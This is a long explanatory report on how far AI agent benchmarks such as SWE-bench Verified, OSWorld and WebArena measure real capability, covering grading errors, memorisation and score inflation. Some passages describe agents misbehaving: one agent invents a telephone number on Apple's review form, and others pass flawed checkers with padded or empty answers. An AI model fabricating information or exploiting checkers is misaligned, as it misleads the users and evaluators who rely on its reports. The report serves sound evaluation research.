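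| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 16% | Original | Reported by OpenAI |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o with Agentless | 33.2% | Verified | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40.9% | Verified | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, several attempts | 80.2% | Verified | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | Verified, 477 tasks | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic |
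| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Anthropic |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | Verified | Anthropic |

Scores on the original SWE-bench and on SWE-bench Verified do not form a single trend. When OpenAI released Verified, the same GPT-4o model with the same Agentless scaffold scored 33.2% on it, compared with 16% on the original, because reviewers had removed many unclear or unfair tasks.

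Developers have also used different numbers of Verified tasks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500. Its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 71% to 76%, depending on its results on the other 23. A change of scaffold can also break the trend in scores. After Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose so much that it retested key models and removed older results from its default graph.

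Scores on SWE-bench Verified seemed to level off at around 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI pointed out that the record had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80.9% in November 2025, and in February Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, according to developers' reports collected by the website There's An AI For That.

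Then Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April. The trade publication R&D World (2026), drawing on developers' documents, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. Anthropic reports 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five trials. Anyone who had taken the plateau at 80% for the limit of what a model could score would therefore have been wrong within two months.

All the SWE-bench Verified records since November 2025 are Anthropic's own results. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, and R&D World's table has no Verified score for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, also omits Verified and reports the harder SWE-bench Pro instead.

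The "Bash Only" table on the SWE-bench website compares models more uniformly because they all receive the same instructions. The software developer Simon Willison noted in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first, about a percentage point ahead of the newer Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Flash was second and MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, was third. The table did not include GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, possibly because outside developers could not yet access it.

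### Comparing the speeds

Agents passed half the human baseline 13 months after WebArena's release and 9 months after OSWorld's. On OSWorld, they passed the full baseline after 20 months with ten attempts per task, and after 22 months with a single attempt. On WebArena, they had not passed it after 40 months. The 13-month figure for WebArena relies on a score self-reported by Jace.AI. The next system above the halfway mark, Amazon's AgentOccam-Judge, came two months later.

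SWE-bench Verified has no human baseline, so this section measures how long the best scores took to pass fixed thresholds. They passed 50% within a year of the benchmark's release in August 2024. They passed 80% after 9 months when agents had several attempts per task, and after 15 months when they had only one. They passed 90% after 20 months. Counting from the original benchmark's release in October 2023 would add about 10 months to each of these times.

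WebArena was surprisingly the slowest, since in January 2025 it looked closer to being solved than OSWorld did. OpenAI's Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena, about 74% of the human baseline, and 38.1% on OSWorld, about 53% of the baseline. A year later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reached 75% of the human baseline on WebArena and 87% on OSWorld. Because these two results come from the same model, a lack of new WebArena entries cannot be the whole explanation for WebArena's slower progress.

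OSWorld scores may have risen faster because XLANG Lab repaired the benchmark's tasks and checkers, while these WebArena scores come from the original version. But the repairs did not raise every system's score, and Operator's fell to about 31%. Developers may also have trained their models more heavily on desktop work. XLANG Lab attributed the leading models' success on OSWorld mainly to extensive recordings of people using computers. If that is right, part of the faster rise reflects developers' effort on this kind of task, and the same models may have improved less at computer work that the recordings did not cover.

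## What does a human-level score say about work outside the test?

An employer can guess at a person's other abilities from their success on OSWorld tasks. Someone who can duplicate a slide can usually also remember what the presentation is for, notice an email that changes the plan, and ask about an instruction that makes no sense. An AI agent may have learned the short task without these other abilities, so any claim that it has them needs separate evidence.

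### Two-minute tasks on a desktop

The median OSWorld task took people about two minutes, but some took 15. Epoch AI suspects that much of the extra time went on learning unfamiliar software such as GIMP, an image editor. By one count that Epoch AI cites, the median task needs only six steps, where a step is a click, text entry or key press. Colouring the background of an open image green takes six. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps, and 5% more than 50. Marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet takes 104.

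OSWorld tasks also rarely involve more than one application. The average is 1.35, according to *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), which introduces a harder successor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified but completes only 20.6% of the successor's tasks, which take a person a median of 1.6 hours.

Epoch AI also checked which skills each task requires. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the pointing and clicking with commands and short Python programs. One task, for example, is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can identify the open file and change it with a few lines of code, because the grading program checks only the finished file. Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python spreadsheet packages even when its scaffold gave it no tool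 for running code.

An agent that gets much of its OSWorld score from writing code could do badly on an insurer's old claims system, which may offer only windows and menus. Writing code is fine for fixing a spreadsheet, because the person who wants it fixed won't mind how the agent does it.

About 10% of the tasks depend on live web pages. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend, and the checker relies on items being at exact positions in TripAdvisor's pages. If TripAdvisor redesigned its site, the task would become impossible, and scores could fall without any agent getting worse.

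Many OSWorld instructions are also ambiguous. One asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this was a reasonable request. Office workers also get vague instructions, but they can usually ask what was meant. The agent has to guess, so its score partly reflects how well it guesses.

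### Small repairs to well-known code

The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compares these estimates with the size of the gold patches.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
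| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not given |

The estimates assume an engineer who can work out the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to solve fewer than 100% of the tasks. The estimates may also be too low. Brand and Denain report that METR had engineers fix six of the issues. Four had estimates of under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six issues are too few to correct the other estimates.

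About 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are requests for new features, and 4% involve reorganising existing code. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and more than 80% come from just five projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have very likely been trained on these projects, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well they would perform on a company's private code, which was not in their training data.

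The screening also made the tasks less like ordinary work. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks its reviewers examined, and the reviewers had flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions. This made the grading fairer, but programmers often receive unclear requests, and finding out what the other person wants is part of the job. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that people wrote these issues and patches for each other, often during long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. SWE-bench gives the agent only the opening message.

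Brand and Denain nevertheless thought saturating the benchmark would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves. Programmers spend significant time fixing such issues, so this ability would matter even if models could do nothing else.

### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they look for more than passing tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

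The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them whether a human or an agent had written each patch. METR asked them to judge patches as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests. Projects usually expect contributors to supply tests with a change, but nobody had told the agents to write any.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

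The unadjusted gap was 35 points, but the adjusted figure is probably fairer, because maintainers who are strict with human patches, or whose standards have risen since the original patch, would presumably be just as strict with AI patches. Strictness about final details does not explain the rest of the gap. Even when METR also counted patches that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met, the models scored only about half as high as on SWE-bench.

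Maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the reported problem and others for breaking something else. They also rejected many patches that more or less worked because the code was poor, for example because it was wordy or didn't follow the project's conventions. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's failures were due to poor code quality rather than failed tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

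Poor code quality causes problems for a project that will maintain the code for years, but it hardly matters to someone who needs a program to work once. An evaluator measuring dangerous capabilities should therefore give less weight to rejections for code quality than to rejections for code that did not work.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of standard. When METR converted both sets of results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. METR warns that these estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified has so few long tasks. The maintainers' scores also seemed to improve by 9.6 points a year less than the test scores, but METR treats this as weak evidence. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

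The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the quality problems. The gap also varied, from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. The study is good evidence that test scores overstated how much finished work agents produced in 2025. But it covered no model released in 2026, so it doesn't show what share of the newest models' patches a maintainer would reject.

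### Web agents on live sites

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) was an influential warning about web agents, but it went out of date within about a year. In early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues tested the benchmark with a very simple agent that searched Google and opened one of the results. The agent succeeded at 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so many of the tasks evidently did not require an agent to find its way around a website.

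Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They started each agent on the relevant site, told it not to use Google, and had at least two people judge every attempt. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%, and the best of them was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

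Scores fell steeply as tasks grew longer. The average success rate was 31.6 points lower on tasks of six to ten steps than on shorter ones, and another 15.4 points lower on tasks of 11 steps or more. Of Operator's failures, 57.7% involved filters or sorting. It often overlooked limits on numbers or dates, so it might have returned a product that cost more than the user's stated maximum.

Operator's WebArena score was a much better guide to its ability than its WebVoyager score. Operator scored 58.1% on WebArena's copied websites, close to its 61.3% on live ones. This comparison covers only one agent, and the tasks were different, but it suggests that WebVoyager's easy tasks and lenient grading were a bigger problem than WebArena's copied websites.

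Agents have since come close to completing all of Online-Mind2Web. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a score of 92.8%. The ranking in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Hark's Handoff agent at 97.67% and Yutori's Navigator n1.5 at 97.3%. Navigator n1.5 scores 96.1% on the hardest tasks, while an earlier Navigator, from November 2025, scored 71.1% on those tasks and 78.7% overall. Developers pay Careerflow to have its reviewers judge their agents' attempts, so the check is external, but Careerflow has a commercial interest. A Princeton University leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, still shows a top score of 42.33%, but its maintainers have stopped adding new models.

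GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites, but 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a repaired version of WebArena, which uses simulated ones. Both test whether an agent can use a browser, and one might expect the live websites to be harder. Online-Mind2Web also leaves out websites with strong protection against bots, which an agent working for a real user would sometimes encounter.

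The differences are even larger across computer-use tests in general. As of August 2026, the best scores listed in Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* were 73.7% on a test of Mac applications, 62.0% on one that imitates a personal assistant's work with a user's own accounts, and 41.2% on one with long tasks that require both code and a graphical interface. Yutori cautions that the scores are not directly comparable because the test conditions differ. Even so, the best agents could fairly be called "human-level at using a computer" based on some of these tests, but clearly not based on others.

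### Do scores on different tests rise together?

A flawed benchmark can still be useful if the models that do better on it also do better elsewhere. For example, if a benchmark always overstates models' abilities by the same amount, its scores will still show whether models are improving.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. A model that ranks highly on a coding test will therefore usually rank highly in mathematics too.

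Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test would score a 2019 model below a 2025 model, which raises the correlation between benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks also had only five models in common. So a correlation of 0.73 is good evidence that benchmarks track progress over several years, but not that they can distinguish between two models from the same month.

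Epoch AI found in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* that a single "general capability" factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. SWE-bench Verified contributes to this factor. OSWorld is more prominent in a smaller second pattern, in which models are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models show it most strongly.

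The general factor might arise because all the scores depend on one underlying ability, so that a model that gets better at OSWorld also gets better at work that nobody has tested. Or developers might be improving each skill separately because customers want all of them. In that case, a high OSWorld score would be a poor guide to work that the developers had not trained the model to do. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate skills, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests separate skills, although it would make sense even if skills transferred well.

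Attempts to predict agents' scores from ordinary tests have had mixed results. *PACE* (2026) used cheap questions that require no agent to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. Its average error was below 4%, and it ranked pairs of models correctly about 85% of the time. *APTBench* (2025), however, found weak and mostly negative correlations between agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and general tests of knowledge, mathematics and code. The results may differ because PACE selected individual questions for their ability to predict agents' scores, while APTBench used each general test's overall score. Some questions in ordinary tests may therefore help predict agents' scores even when the tests' overall scores do not.

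Even a perfect correlation between benchmarks would show only how models rank against each other, not how they compare with people. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, which makes it difficult to put humans and AI on one scale. *OSWORLD 2.0* found that tasks people consider easy often remain hard for agents. A model that passes the human baseline on OSWorld will therefore probably beat older models on the next test, but it could still do much worse than a person.

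### Long jobs outside the benchmarks

The most direct way to test whether agents can do longer work is to assign it to them. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the program, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The project cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was spent on developing the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

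The agent also invented a telephone number for Apple's review form. A checker that tested only whether the app was in the store would have missed this.

Other projects have been far larger than anything in SWE-bench Verified. Kapoor and colleagues describe how the researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude agents to build a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler could compile Linux, and the experiment cost about $20,000. In another project, hundreds of agents together wrote a million-line web browser.

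Such results suggest that benchmarks can also understate what agents can do. Spending $20,000 on each of 500 tasks would cost $10 million, so benchmark agents work with small budgets. Agents can also fail because of an obstacle that a person could clear in seconds, such as a CAPTCHA. And a benchmark reports an agent's average performance, not its best.

But one success does not show how often an agent would succeed. The people who run these projects can step in when something goes wrong, and they often write the only account of what happened. Recent gains in capability may also have made agents only slightly more reliable, according to a finding cited in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents' failures.

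Most of the impressive examples are also in programming. In the projects Kapoor and colleagues surveyed, the tasks agents could do by looking at a screen were 10 to 100 times shorter than those they could do in text. The long projects therefore suggest that rising SWE-bench scores reflect a real improvement in coding, but they give much less reason to think that an agent with a human-level OSWorld score could take over a day of office work.

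## How many passes and failures are grading errors?

A score can also be inaccurate on the benchmark's own tasks, because checkers make mistakes. A *false fail* is a correct result that the checker rejects, and a *false pass* is a wrong or incomplete result that it accepts.

One false fail comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. An agent could make the diagrams correct and still fail, because the test file does not load unless a function with that name exists.

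*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a false pass on a WebArena task. The agent had to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge model accepted it. Such mistakes may be uncommon, since Zhou and colleagues had agreed with nearly all of the judge's decisions they checked.

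### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's February 2026 audit found serious faults in about 82 of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks (59.4%). OpenAI used 64 runs of o3 to choose tasks where false fails were most likely. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

In about 49 of the faulty tasks (35.5% of the sample), the tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the solution, as in the pylint example. In about 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for things the description had not asked for. In one such task, from the algebra system SymPy, the original programmer had fixed three separate problems in one function. The tests cover all three, but the agent's task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining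 seven or so tasks had other faults.

According to the audit, at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, have serious faults. The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, and Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that OpenAI chose those tasks because a model had trouble with them. A task that o3 solved in every run cannot have tests that reject every reasonable solution.

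*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) used two AI models to review all 500 tasks. The models read the issue and the tests, but not the human solution, and judged whether a competent developer could write a correct fix that the tests would reject. A task counted as too strict only if both models flagged it. Aggarwal and Hu first tested the method on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and agents' results had shown to be either too strict or fine. It caught 89% of the strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

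On the full benchmark, they flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. In one of them, Django crashes when someone submits an extremely large year, month or day in a date form. The tests require the repaired code to return exactly "0-0-0", although the issue doesn't specify a return value.

A patch that fails an overly strict test may still be wrong, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, removing only requirements the issue did not specify. They then regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best public submissions. Each patch had failed the issue's own tests without breaking anything else. With the looser tests, 61% passed.

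Some of those patches are probably still wrong, because looser tests also pass more incorrect patches. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither reviewer had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the case in the issue but missed a related one. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two reviewers, so the regrading is not an independent check of the flags. If every regraded pass were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or nine percentage points, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit.

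### The 84% ceiling

The ceiling of about 84% assumes that a solver knows only the issue and the code, fails all 82 faulty tasks and solves everything else:

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 418 ÷ 500 = 83.6%

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was less than three points below this line, so the models seemed to have nearly run out of tasks they could fairly pass.

But Claude Opus 5 later scored 96.0%, passing 480 of the 500 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 62 of the 82 faulty tasks, even if it passed all of the other 418.

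One possible explanation is that the model had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI first suspected this of its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible.

Another is that many faulty tasks are very hard but not impossible. OpenAI itself described them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and acknowledged that some models might think to create the function that the pylint tests import. An agent can also make the required choice by luck, or because it is the most natural one. Aggarwal and Hu found that nearly all the leading submissions passed a few tasks whose tests required an arbitrary detail, such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list.

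Their results also show how much a strict test usually lowers the success rate. The 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. A solver that passed 31% of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks and all the others would score about 89%, so a score a few points above 84% is weak evidence of memorised solutions.

A score of 96% is harder to explain by luck. Claude Opus 5 solved 480 tasks, so it must have passed at least 97 (83%) of the 117 that Aggarwal and Hu flagged. The earlier agents passed 31% of them on average. Claude Opus 5 may have been much better at working out what a project's programmers would want, or it may have remembered some of what they did. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

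### Correct work that fails on websites and desktops

The best evidence on false fails for web and desktop agents comes from *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which examined 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models separately reviewed each run's full record, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

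Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong according to the final labels. In 16 of these, the agent had done the task, and in the other seven, the task was broken and no agent could have done it.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
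| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena (office administration software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In one WebArena run, five of a forum's top ten posts about books recommended a single book. The agent correctly listed those five, but the checker rejected its answer. One OSWorld task concerns the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery data to read. The audit found no errors in WorkArena's checkers, which look up specific fields in a database.

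The overall rate of grading errors is more reliable than the rate for any one benchmark. Each benchmark has so few runs that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 42% on WebArena and from 10% to 29% on OSWorld. The rate also depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong was 20.2% and 13.5% for the two groups of people, and 13.5% and 7.7% for the two models.

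Wrongly recorded failures lower an agent's score more when it fails often. If 17.5% of failures on OSWorld were wrong verdicts, an agent that scored 40% should have scored about 10 points higher, but an agent that scored 85% should have scored less than 3 points higher. The rate probably rises as agents improve, because they stop failing ordinary tasks and faulty tasks make up more of their remaining failures.

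Checkers can also become less accurate as websites change. When Zhu and colleagues examined the original OSWorld in 2025, 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because real websites had changed their addresses, layouts or features. This lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. On the full set of 369 tasks, 13 broken tasks account for about 3.5 points. XLANG later repaired the benchmark, but some errors remained, since the OSWorld runs in which Dong and colleagues found errors came from the repaired version.

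### Wrong work that passes

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their results don't show how many passes were undeserved. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure this on SWE-bench Verified. It used a language model to write stricter tests in two stages. First, the model wrote tests for parts of the code that the human fix affected but the existing tests might not reach. Next, it wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

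Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, used the same tests and found that the median agent among the top 30 lost 17.7% of its passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2%.

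One task concerns how Django gives a password to the program that connects to a PostgreSQL database. Django has to use an environment variable, which can only hold text. The human fix converted the password to text first, but 25 of the agents' patches did not. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so all 25 patches passed. With those patches, a user who entered the password as a number would get an error.

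Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by hand. They judged that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed unusual ones.

Stricter tests can create new false fails, especially when a model that can see the human fix writes them. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks required details specific to the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks would reduce the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%.

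A more conservative estimate comes from an earlier study, PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues review. SWE-bench runs only some of the tests that a project's developers wrote. PatchDiff ran all of them on 877 passing patches from three systems, and 68 (7.8%) failed. Developers wrote these tests for ordinary use, so they are less open to the objection that a model designed them around one solution.

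PatchDiff also compared the 877 patches with the human fixes on new inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Between 8% and 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified may therefore be wrong. That range would be hard to narrow much because the issues often do not specify what the software should do in unusual cases.

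The same gap makes it difficult to correct a score for both kinds of error at once, because the correction for false fails relies on a generous reading of the issues and the correction for false passes relies on a strict one. Together they would add as many as 9 points to a typical leading agent's score and subtract about 15, leaving it about 6 points lower, but applying either standard consistently would make one of the corrections smaller. A generous reader might say, for example, that nobody had asked Django to accept numbers as passwords, so the 25 patches were correct and the new test was too strict.

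WebArena also passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones. Zhu and colleagues estimate that it overstates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because some checkers look for the right answer anywhere in a reply, so an agent can pass by including a lot of irrelevant text, and partly because the judge model accepts an empty reply when a task is impossible. If the 21.7% rate of false fails also held for the best agent, which fails about 26% of the tasks, its score would be nearly 6 points too low. The two kinds of error might roughly cancel out in the total score, but many individual tasks would still be graded wrongly.

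### A checklist for preventing errors

Zhu and colleagues turned the problems they found into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. The first is *task validity*: an agent should be able to do a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is *outcome validity*: the checker should pass the agent's work if and only if the agent has done the task. A battery question on a machine without battery data violates the first requirement, and the judge model violated the second when it accepted 53 minutes.

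The checklist translates these requirements into practical steps. For example, developers should:

- fix the versions of websites and software, and clear the machine between tasks;
- keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them;
- write a program that solves every task, to show that the tasks are possible;
- accept correct answers in different words;
- check for changes that the agent should not have made;
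- compare a judge model's decisions with people's;
- report the score of an agent that does nothing.

The last step takes little work and can reveal a serious problem. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that does nothing scores 38%, higher than an agent based on GPT-4o. Many of the customers' requests are impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket, and for these requests the checker passes any agent that leaves the booking unchanged.

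Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

The checklist would not have caught the pylint problem, however. SWE-bench Verified met its requirement for solvable tasks because every issue came with a working human fix. But the human fix passes the pylint tests because its author chose the name that the tests import, which doesn't show that a different correct solution would pass. A better check would be to ask programmers who have never seen the fix to solve the task, and then read any solutions that fail. This would also provide the human baseline that SWE-bench lacks.

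### Why the direction of the error matters for safety

False fails hide ability, so they are the more dangerous error in a rule-out test. They also seem to be more common on hard tasks, which developers tend to use for such tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a larger share of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic used only the hardest in the test for its autonomy checkpoint.

In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 20.4 tasks, about two short of the threshold. If the grading tests consistently rejected correct solutions to just three tasks, its true score was above the threshold. But if 17.7% of its passing patches were wrong, it solved only about 17 tasks.

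False passes make agents look more capable than they are. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, had this problem during its development. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The checker looked for the pause command in the database's log but didn't confirm that the database had carried it out, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated the results by 32.5%.

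Such errors usually lead to false alarms, but they can also hide a real increase in danger. Suppose a faulty checker gives a model a score of 50% when its true success rate is 20%. If a later model scores 55% and its true success rate is 50%, the developer will see a small improvement even though the true rate has more than doubled.

Developers can reduce both risks by reading the runs that matter most to the decision. Before treating a low score as reassurance, they should look for correct work among the failures. If a model solves 20 tasks on a 45-task test, engineers can read all 25 failures from each attempt. Before acting on a high score, they should check the passes. They need complete records in either case. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the computer-use runs, the number of false fails their AI reviewers found fell from 14 to 8 for one model and from 10 to 6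 for the other.

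## What happens to a score when developers compete on it?

Grading errors affect scores even when nobody tries to exploit them. Developers also have strong reasons to push their scores up, because customers and investors use benchmarks to choose between AI systems. Goodhart's law describes the usual result: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975.

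*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model of the problem:

measure = goal + discrepancy

A benchmark score depends on the ability it is meant to measure and on other factors, such as luck or memorised answers. Picking the highest score favours systems that are able, but also systems that these other factors help. If the effects of these factors follow a normal distribution, in which very large values are extremely rare, the score remains a reasonable guide to ability. But if a few systems get far larger boosts than the rest, the highest scores can belong to less able systems.

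Developers can raise a benchmark score in at least five ways, only some of which improve the agent. They can publish the best of many results, train on the tasks, train on imitations of the test environment, alter the test, or get credit for tasks the agent has not done.

### Picking the best run or scaffold

An agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even when they set the models' randomness setting to zero. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

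Suppose a developer ran the whole benchmark ten times, got scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and published the best one. On average, the published score would be about 2.3 points higher than the agent's average score, with no change to the agent. Publishing the average of all the runs avoids this, and Anthropic did so for its five trials of Claude Opus 5.

Results on long office tasks can vary even more between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model tried the same task three times. One attempt scored zero, and another completed one stage before stalling.

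Agent S3 makes ten attempts at each OSWorld task and chooses among them without seeing the grades, so users can get the same benefit by paying for the extra attempts. If a developer chose among the attempts after seeing the grades, users would have no way to get the resulting improvement.

Developers can also try many scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared public SWE-bench Verified submissions that used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. Among all models with at least two scaffolds, the median difference was 15.6 points. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold made a median difference of 12.0 points, so the scaffold mattered about as much as the model.

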